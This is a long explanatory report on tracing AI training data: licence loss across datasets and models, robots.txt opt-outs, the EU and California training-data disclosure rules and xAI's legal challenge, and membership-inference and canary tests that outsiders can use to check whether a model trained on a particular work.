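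More recent audits trace licences beyond datasets to models and applications. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. They found that 96.5 per cent of datasets labelled with these licences did not include the licence text. Even when a dataset included both, only 28 per cent of the models trained on it kept the notice.

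*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among chains with a licence at every stage, permissive terms reached the application 95.1 per cent of the time, while the terms of each type of restrictive licence did so less than 7 per cent of the time.

A few popular models have a large effect on these figures. One language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 21 declared training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15 per cent of the total. Nine of its datasets have no licence, and three require anything derived from them to carry the same terms, yet its publisher gave the model a permissive licence. This may be lawful, because courts have not settled when a model must follow the terms of its training data. The audit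 measures how often information about those terms disappears, without determining whether anyone broke the law.

A wrong licence label can still be costly. Someone released Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, under a permissive licence that the books' owners had never granted. Jewitt and colleagues link Books3 to a lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the court accepted training on books as fair use, but not acquiring and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

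### Permission to crawl

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, and only the site's owner can set its rules, so a novelist whose chapter has been copied onto someone else's site cannot use it to ask crawlers to avoid the copy.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived robots.txt files to track how permissions changed at 14,000 websites behind three public training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the datasets' text came from sites that completely blocked at least one AI organisation. By April 2024, the figure was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent within a year. These figures include sites that blocked only OpenAI, which site owners blocked far more often than Google. Many sites' terms of service also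 contradicted their robots.txt files. In one dataset, C4, terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of the text, but robots.txt still allowed it for much of that text.

Later studies count websites instead of text, so they do not show whether the rise continued at the same pace. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with a quarter of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 55 per cent of those rated high for factual reporting blocked it, but only 4 per cent of those rated low. A developer that respects these choices could therefore end up training on less reliable news.

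AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of leading sites block Common Crawl. It first reported 26.1 per cent because it counted 715 sites as blocking every crawler when they denied access to their robots.txt files. Under the technical standard, a crawler may treat such sites as having no restrictions.

Current permissions also do not show what an owner allowed on the day of the crawl. FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational text, keeps the address and crawl date of each passage. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used these records to calculate that over 20 per cent of its pre-2024 text came from sites that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Many owners probably changed their minds after the crawl. Common Crawl keeps dated copies of robots.txt, so a developer could store the relevant copy with each page.

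In October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to recognise a shared robots.txt rule, drafted by an Anthropic employee, that lets website owners refuse AI training. None of the three was applying it yet, according to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Website owners will struggle to check whether the rule works, because no major crawler operator reports which web addresses it has used for training, as PPC Land noted in August.

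### Synthetic and purchased data

Text written by a model comes from the model, the instructions it received and any human writing it reworked. If a model turns a teacher's page into 20 exercises, the exercises may contain none of her sentences, and a search for them would find nothing. The terms for using model-written text are also unclear. OpenAI's terms banned using its models' output to build competing models, but Mahari and colleagues note that this ban may not bind someone who got the output from a third party.

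In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the history of post-training datasets, many of them partly synthetic. They started with 83 popular datasets and had AI agents read each one's documentation to identify its sources, then do the same for those sources. The agents found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One maths dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38 per cent of the questions in a test called Omni-Math. Its creators had inherited the questions from other datasets rather than including the test directly. Omni-Math scores would therefore mean little for a model trained on Caco-1.3M. The method works only where somebody documented the sources, and people had to check the agents' less certain findings.

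Suppose a developer buys photographs from a broker, which bought them from the maker of a photo app. The contract may show that the broker promised it had the rights, but not that the photographers agreed. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that datasheets ask whether personal data came from the people themselves or from third parties. But the developer could truthfully answer "third parties" without knowing anything about the photographers. The broker may also not want to name its suppliers, in case the developer buys directly from them next time.

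### What the records cost

Recovering lost information takes a lot of work. Volunteers for the Data Provenance Initiative went through about 500 academic papers to find out where the text in datasets originally came from. IBM says its staff have to follow up by hand when public information is missing or wrong.

It is much easier to keep this information from the start than to reconstruct it later. A crawler already has the address, the date and the robots.txt file, and a computer can calculate hashes automatically. Hugging Face already has a field where publishers can list a model's training datasets. Finding the author of every page and asking for permission would take far more work, so a developer could have excellent records and still not know whether the teacher would have agreed.

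A complete list of addresses would also be useful evidence against a developer in a copyright lawsuit. So a company that considers only its own interests may keep worse records than its customers, its auditors or the teacher would want.

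## Do training-data disclosure laws tell the public what it needs to know?

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Neither makes a developer state whether it used a particular book or picture, which is what many authors and illustrators most want to know. The summaries can still give them leads, but most published so far are vague even about topics the laws expressly cover.

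### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, even if they give the model away. They must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, but not material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question.

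In the first part of the form, the provider names itself and the model, and lists the types of data it used, their languages and the date it last collected data. It also chooses a size range for each type. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is voluntary, gives no credit for an answer that vague.

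The second part covers the sources of the data, and the amount of detail required varies a lot from one source to another.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it, and a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rights-holders | Whether it used any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
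| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
| Its own users | Whether it used their conversations with the model or data from its other services, and which services |
| Other AI models | The names of any on the market that generated training data, and information about any that are not |
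| Anything else | A description, for example of printed text that it digitised itself |

In the third part, the provider describes how it respected rights-holders' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A developer that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. Books3, the collection of 196,640 pirated books, would come to about 26 billion tokens if the average book had 130,000. The developer could therefore describe the collection in general terms without naming it, and an author would not know to look for her novel in it.

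The rule on websites has a similar effect, because providers may leave out the domains with the least content. An illustrator who shows 60 drawings on her own site would probably not find it on the list. Small companies can list even fewer domains, the top 5 per cent or 1,000, whichever is lower. A developer that relies on Common Crawl's archive instead of running its own crawler doesn't have to list any, since the archive counts as a public dataset. If rights-holders ask whether a provider used protected work from an unlisted domain, the Commission recommends that the provider tell them, but the provider may refuse.

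The Commission says these differences balance the public's interests against trade secrets. Providers don't have to disclose how much of each source they used because competitors could learn from the mixture. They can disclose little about licensed data because the rights-holders already know about the deal. That makes sense for a newspaper that negotiated its own contract, but less sense for an illustrator whose picture agency licensed thousands of artists' work at once. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the form, complains that the Commission settled for broad ranges instead of precise figures on dataset size and composition.

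The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the provider must publish the summary by the time a model goes on the EU market. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably recover the information. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules. It can order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the provider filled in the form correctly, but not whether it used a specific work. If a provider left a website off its list, the AI Office might never find out unless someone else had evidence.

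### Who has published a summary

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries. It divides the form into 242 small checks, called metrics. For instance, one metric covers whether the provider gives its name, and another whether it gives its contact details. Some metrics measure transparency, meaning that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The others measure usefulness, meaning that people can find and understand the information well enough to act on it. An evaluator gives each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 points and weights it by importance. The researchers then average the results and convert them into two letter grades.

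In January 2026, an extensive search found only four summaries to grade, all from smaller organisations, and an unlabelled Microsoft file with a similar structure. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing that followed the form, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate...*.

That changed around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which employs Blankvoort and Pandit, had counted 39 summaries by August 7 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could not find any. The threat of fines probably contributed to the increase, although developers also released many new models in those months. One summary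 can cover several models, so the two figures do not give a compliance rate.

The 46 models include four versions of IBM's Granite and two models from Writer, although IBM and Writer had the highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. The lab calls its list preliminary and may have missed some documents, because providers put them in places where few people would look. It found some by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host every summary on one website, which would also make missing ones obvious.

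### How good the summaries are

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. The table combines grades such as C and C+.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Most of the highest grades went to small or publicly supported projects, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI got more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The deadline seems to have led to more documents but not much more detailed ones, since average grades in August were also around C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

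Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss AI Initiative, had the best of the summaries examined in January, scoring 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Its developers followed the form closely, filled in every field and stated when a section did not apply, so readers could tell whether the developers had not done something or had chosen not to disclose it. The summary lost a few points, partly for including irrelevant information.

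Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 per cent. Whole sections were missing, including the one on user data. In reply to one question about training data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question. However, the file was not labelled as a public summary, and Microsoft should have until August 2027 to publish one because it released Phi-4 in 2024.

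A company can get a high grade without telling the public much. Bria AI, which makes image generators, says it trained Bria 3.2 only on licensed data. Bria did well with a short document because the form requires very little detail about licensed data and the researchers disregard fields that do not apply. The lab now gives it a B+ and an A+, while Midjourney, a better-known maker of image generators, got a D and a D+. An illustrator would learn from Bria's document that the company claims to have licences, which is valuable. But Bria did not have to name the agencies it dealt with, so she would still have to ask her own agency whether it had sold her work.

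The grades also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who chose the metrics and their weights without testing them with providers, rights-holders or regulators. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but two people scoring independently might have found some. The researchers also counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers that go further than the law requires. A provider can therefore comply fully and still lose points, so a C doesn't prove a violation. The researchers could not compare the summaries with the developers' data, so even an A doesn't prove that a summary is true.

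### What providers leave out

Some gaps depend little on how the metrics are weighted. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, even though the form requires a list of the main ones. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not identify any of the domains the company had scraped.

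Most providers said that they had used Common Crawl, but not which version. This omission prevents one of the few checks an outsider could make. If an illustrator knew which crawls a developer had used, she could look for her website among the addresses Common Crawl lists for each one. If her pages were missing, she would know that the developer had not taken them from those crawls, though finding them there would not prove that they were used in training, since the developer might have filtered them out first.

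Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Website owners need a crawler's name to block it in their robots.txt file, so the omission makes it harder for them to prevent future collection of their work, as well as to find out whether it has already been collected.

In other answers, providers gave information but committed to very little. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" methods to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question. Google covered a family of models in a single document, so readers could not tell which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, which often differed in important ways.

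The companies have given few public explanations. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January report by Euractiv, a news site covering EU politics, in which Google and OpenAI said they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not respond. The researchers also wrote to the four organisations whose labelled summaries they had graded. Only the Apertus team replied before the paper was finished. It agreed that the problems were real and promised to take them into account next time.

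Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission has questioned whether the leading companies comply, because their disclosures are vague. The AI Accountability Lab, again citing Euractiv, adds that the AI Office is investigating the summaries. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent such providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Until then, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative. The office has also opened a channel for complaints. An illustrator who finds that a company has not listed any of the websites it crawled could report the gap there without having to prove that the company had copied her work.

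### California's twelve topics

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI that the public in California can use, including free products and anything released since the start of 2022. It has no exemption for small companies, but it does exempt some systems for security, aviation and defence. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the twelve topics that a developer's "high-level summary" must cover:

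- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes work protected by copyright or other intellectual property rights, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
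- how the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

As written, this law is stricter than the EU form in some ways. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, with no 3 per cent threshold, and must address copyright directly. But the law does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and there is no standard form. It also sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

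OpenAI's first document shows how little a company may choose to disclose. It divides the data for all of its systems into a few broad categories, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, complains that copyright holders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. xAI's document also uses broad categories. Neither document would help a novelist much in finding out whether her book was used, since almost any digital book could fit one of the categories.

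Orr doubts that longer lists of datasets would solve the problem, because they would not show why a developer chose some material and rejected the rest. For example, companies do not disclose how their crawlers select pages, and earlier research found that this selection can favour older, well-connected websites in English. This is a good objection if the aim is to find out why a model treats some groups badly. It matters less to an author who only wants to know whether a company used her novel, because a complete list would help her greatly even without an explanation of the company's choices.

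### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It posted its own brief disclosure the next day. It then asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes how he dealt with each of the company's three arguments.

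xAI argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing the company to reveal it would amount to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way, and it conceded that many companies use overlapping data. The company might do better later in the case with specific evidence, which courts can allow parties to file confidentially.

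xAI's second argument concerned the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. xAI asked for strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. The judge decided that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products. He therefore applied a less demanding test, under which California had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He found it hard to believe that information about training data could not help any consumer, but said there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether the law went further than it needed to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which is not enough for an injunction.

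xAI also called the law too vague, since it does not define terms such as "dataset". The judge noted that the company had used that word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law calls only for factual, high-level descriptions, and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. As Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, it thinks courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

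The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is difficult for California because the two parts of its defence conflict. Summaries as general as OpenAI's reveal few secrets but do little to help consumers, and requiring enough detail to help them would make xAI's complaint about trade secrets more plausible.

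The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. A ruling for xAI would only suspend enforcement against the company while the lower court considers the rest of the case. A ruling for California might not do much for authors and illustrators, because the state defends the law mainly as a way of informing customers. The court could accept that customers need a general description of the data without deciding that artists are entitled to a list of works.

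### What an illustrator or author can learn

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a company trained an image generator on a drawing she published on her website in June 2026. The most useful fact in the EU summary may be the date the company last collected data. If that was in March 2026, the drawing was not in the training data, unless she had posted it somewhere earlier or the company continued training the model afterwards. If the company collected data after she published the drawing, she can see whether it used public image datasets and search any that it names. If it names its crawler, she can check her website's records for the crawler's visits and block it in future.

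Those records could show that the crawler downloaded the page with her drawing, but the company may have discarded the picture before training. Or her site may have no record of a visit because the company got the drawing from a fan's social media account. A list of domains would then show only the name of the social network, which hosts millions of other pictures.

A novelist would usually learn less, because a book can reach a developer in many ways. The developer might have licensed the text from her publisher, bought it as part of a private collection, scanned a printed copy or downloaded it from a pirate library. The EU form covers each of these, but usually requires only a general description. In California, the developer must also state whether its data includes copyrighted work. For a large language model, the answer is almost certainly yes, whether or not her novel was included.

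Either of them can write to the company and ask, but it does not have to reply. If it refuses, she could test the model for traces of her work or go to court to try to obtain the company's records.

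## Can outsiders test whether a model was trained on a particular work?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a developer trained a model on a particular work. The best evidence is a random string that the author planted before publication, or a long passage that the model reproduces almost word for word. Neither is available for most works. Researchers have also devised tests based on how well a model predicts a text, but these are wrong too often to prove that a developer used a given novel.

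### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a test used to try to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues studied it as a threat to privacy in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, so learning that it included someone's record would reveal that the person had been in hospital. An author who suspects a company of training a model on her novel, by contrast, wants the test to succeed.

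Most tests of language models use a quantity called loss. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss on a text is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. If the model typically gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent, its loss is 0.69, and at 25 per cent it is 1.39. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so a model usually predicts text from that data a little better than similar text from elsewhere.

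The simplest test flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a set threshold. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. A romance full of stock phrases that wasn't in the training data may have a lower loss than an experimental novel that was.

The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this by comparing the model with others, called reference models:

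1. The tester gathers a large pool of texts that includes the one in question.
2. The tester trains many models similar to the target, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them train on the text.
3. The tester measures the loss on the text in both groups of models.
4. The tester calculates how likely the target model's loss would be in each group, and divides one figure by the other.

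Suppose the loss on a novel averages 2.9 among models trained on it and 3.1 among models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.95 and losses in each group follow a bell curve, that result is about 2.7 times as likely for a model trained on the novel. Comparing the two groups keeps stock phrases from misleading the tester, because they lower the loss in both.

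Many commercial services show only a model's answers, not its probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that needs only the answers. The tester gives the model the start of a text, collects several continuations and compares each with the real one. The score can be the share of the real continuation covered by word sequences of at least a set length that also appear in the model's version. If the highest score is high enough, the test flags the text as likely training data.

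On Wikipedia articles, this test had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64 for versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, compared with about 0.55 for an earlier test that also used only outputs. The AUC is the chance that a test scores a random item from the training data higher than a random item from outside it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. The newer GPT-4o was harder to test, which Hallinan and colleagues interpret as a sign of better privacy protection. But it also leaves authors with less evidence of whether their books were used, since a company can make a model harder to test without training it on fewer books.

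### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 of 1,000 books, and a test correctly flags 60 per cent of the books used. The test also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the books that were not used, which is its false positive rate. It therefore flags 60 books that were in the training data and 45 of the 900 that were not, so a flagged book has only a 57 per cent chance of having been in the training data.

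The table shows how the same test performs when the developer used more or fewer of the 1,000 books.

| Books the developer used | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 25 | 8% | 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 43% | 92% |
| 10 | 6 | About 50 | 89% | 95% |

Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 books that the test classifies correctly. It rises down the table even as the flags become less reliable, because every unused book that the test doesn't flag counts as a correct classification. In the last row, a test that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

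Researchers often use equal numbers of items from inside and outside the training data, as in the first row. An author usually doesn't know which row applies to her. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that a test with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones with false positive rates that no court would tolerate. They call for a standard benchmark with several measures. For an accusation, the most useful measure is how many training items a test catches when its false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the test in the second row would wrongly flag about one book instead of 45, but it would also catch fewer of the books the developer used.

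### Results on language models

Early results on language models looked promising, with some tests reaching an AUC of about 0.8. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights. The developers had trained these models on the Pile, a public dataset, but had held part of it back, so the researchers knew which texts had been used in training. Every test had an AUC below 0.6 on almost every kind of text except computer code. The simple loss threshold had an AUC of 0.513 on the largest model with a mixture of all the texts.

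Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers train large models on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Texts also overlap, which makes it less clear what "not in the training data" means. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data. The researchers also found that when they changed a few words in a training text, the tests often classified it as new, with more confidence than they did texts that really were new. A novelist might therefore get a negative result if the developer used a slightly different edition of the book.

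The earlier, better results came largely from a flaw in the benchmarks. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from after 2023 as non-training items. An article that mentions a referendum in February 2023 is obviously new. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) recount in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* that a simple program could sort the articles in such benchmarks almost perfectly from their vocabulary, without using the model. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in some of their own tests. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles.

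Earlier tests may have failed because they were too crude. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used the likelihood-ratio attack, one of the strongest available, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for most of their tests. When they trained the models with the usual single pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

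The test worked better when a model was trained on the same data more than once. When the researchers trained one small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Another model's AUC reached 0.80 after ten passes through the data. A famous book that appears on hundreds of websites may therefore be easier to detect than an obscure one, although it is also more likely to be quoted elsewhere.

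The attack was more reliable for its most confident predictions, but still not reliable enough to support an accusation. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Guessing would have found about 500, since half of the pool was training data. Many individual predictions could also change when the researchers retrained a model on the same texts in a different order.

These results are probably better than an author could get. Few outsiders can afford to train even one model comparable to a current commercial one, let alone 128, and they would not know the developer's data or methods.

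### New signals in 2026

Researchers have since looked for stronger signals inside the model, which requires white-box access. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tests for training data using attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the model's processing of the others. The test identified 87.9 per cent of training items at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Because this result came from WikiMIA, the test may have learned to tell old articles from new ones, and the result may not hold for ordinary texts. On computer code from Duan and colleagues' fairer benchmark, some attention signals also separated training items from other items better than older tests did, but that comparison used the best of many signals.

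In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) slightly adjust a model's weights so that it predicts an item worse, then measure how much its internal state changes. They report much better results than earlier tests, but they first trained the models further on the items they were looking for, so that the models would memorise them. Some of the comparison items were questions with wrong answers, so the test may partly detect whether an answer is true. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the internal state changes more or less for training items than for others.

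In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models using only their answers. They had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each item, and counted the item as training data if the model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC was 0.873, again on models with extra training on the items in question. If each question has four options, as in the paper's examples, random guessing would get an item counted as training data 26 per cent of the time. A model could also answer questions about a novel correctly because it learned the plot from reviews.

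Companies often use this kind of extra training to adapt a model to their own documents, so these tests may help check whether a company used a particular client's files. They don't yet show that anyone can detect one novel in a training set of trillions of tokens.

### Why nobody knows the false positive rate

An author who presents a positive result has to show how often the test produces false positives. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this is impossible for large commercial models. The author would need to train many models exactly as the developer did, but without her novel, and measure how often the test still flagged it. Hayes and colleagues could do something similar because they controlled all the data and trained every model themselves.

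Trying the test on other books that were not used in training does not reveal its false positive rate for the novel. Zhang and colleagues show this with a deliberately extreme example. Suppose that a model trained without the novel would, by chance, have a low loss on it in half of all possible training runs, but would have a high loss on every other unused book. The false positive rate for the novel is then 50 per cent, but an author who tried the test on 1,000 other unused books would find no false positives and conclude that the test was completely reliable.

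Suitable books for comparison are also hard to find. Books published after the developer stopped collecting data differ from earlier ones in subject and style, as the Wikipedia articles did. An author could compare texts from just before and just after that date, but this would help only with works published near it. The official date may be wrong, and a company that collected its last data in April may not have visited a particular website since the previous year.

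Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, considered how a developer sued by an author might respond in court. They found that tests often flag items that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. The developer could run the author's test on similar items it had never used, show the judge how many the test flagged, and argue that the test detects a type of writing rather than a particular book.

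A positive result from membership inference is weak evidence by itself. It might help persuade a judge to let an author's expert inspect the developer's records, which usually requires less than proof. A negative result does little to clear the developer, because even the strongest tests miss many of the items the developer used.

### Planting a random string

A canary is a random string that a publisher plants in a document so that later traces of it in a model show that the document was used in training. Outsiders usually have no version of the model trained without the document to compare against. But because the publisher chose the string at random, they can compare the model's response to it with its responses to other strings they could have chosen.

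Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lottery and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, the publisher measures a model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer never used the page, the lottery had no connection with the model, so the published string is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. It will come first by chance once in 1,000 times. If the publisher counts any of the top k places among N strings as a positive result, then:

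false positive rate ≤ k/N

Accepting the top ten places would therefore give a rate of at most 1 per cent. The tester doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model or what else was in the data. The limit holds even if the model favours some strings for no good reason, because the lottery was no more likely to choose those strings than any others.

For the guarantee to hold, the choice must be truly random, and the publisher should be able to prove that it fixed the list in advance, for example by depositing a hash of it with a third party. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could add a random nine-digit number to every article. An unusual character name would not work, because reviewers and fans would repeat it.

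A match is weaker evidence when it comes from many tests. If 1,000 publishers each tested a model that had used none of their pages, on average one of them would see its string come first by chance. A court should therefore ask how many pages and models the publisher tested before it found a match.

Canaries can easily miss real use. The software that cleans web pages may delete hidden text while keeping the article, and a model may retain no trace of a string it processed only once. The method also cannot help with works already in circulation. But when a canary does produce a match, both sides in a court case can calculate the false positive rate, which no ordinary membership test allows. The publisher needs the model's probabilities to rank the strings. If the service does not provide them, a judge could order the developer to run the test, and the developer would not have to hand over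 its data.

Watermarks use the same idea for AI-generated text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the program writing the text slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the preference. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could detect it when 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be 500 billion tokens, far more than any author writes. To watermark a novel this way, the novelist would also have to let a program choose some of the words.

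### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference tests many passages together instead of one at a time. Suppose passages a developer used for training score, on average, 0.1 standard deviations higher on a membership test than comparable passages it did not use. That gap is too small to show reliably whether any single passage was used. But with 5,000 independent passages of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02 standard deviations. The gap is five times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

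Comparable passages are hard to find. Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024 that authors could use unpublished drafts for comparison, since no developer could have collected them. Zhang and colleagues object that the final version of a text usually differs from its drafts in quality and completeness. A model might predict the more polished final version better even if the developer had not trained on it. The test would then wrongly indicate training, and testing more passages would make that result look more certain.

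Publishing a work also changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt from the books but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and news stories. The model will still predict sentences about Harry Potter better than the same sentences about Leo Osborne, because Harry Potter's name appears all over the web. A fair comparison would require training data in which people had written about Leo Osborne instead.

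The method looks more promising for unpublished or little-known collections, such as a company's archive of manuals, because they are reviewed and quoted less. A court would need evidence that the two sets of passages were alike before the developer collected any data. The owner could provide this by dividing the archive at random and publishing only one half.

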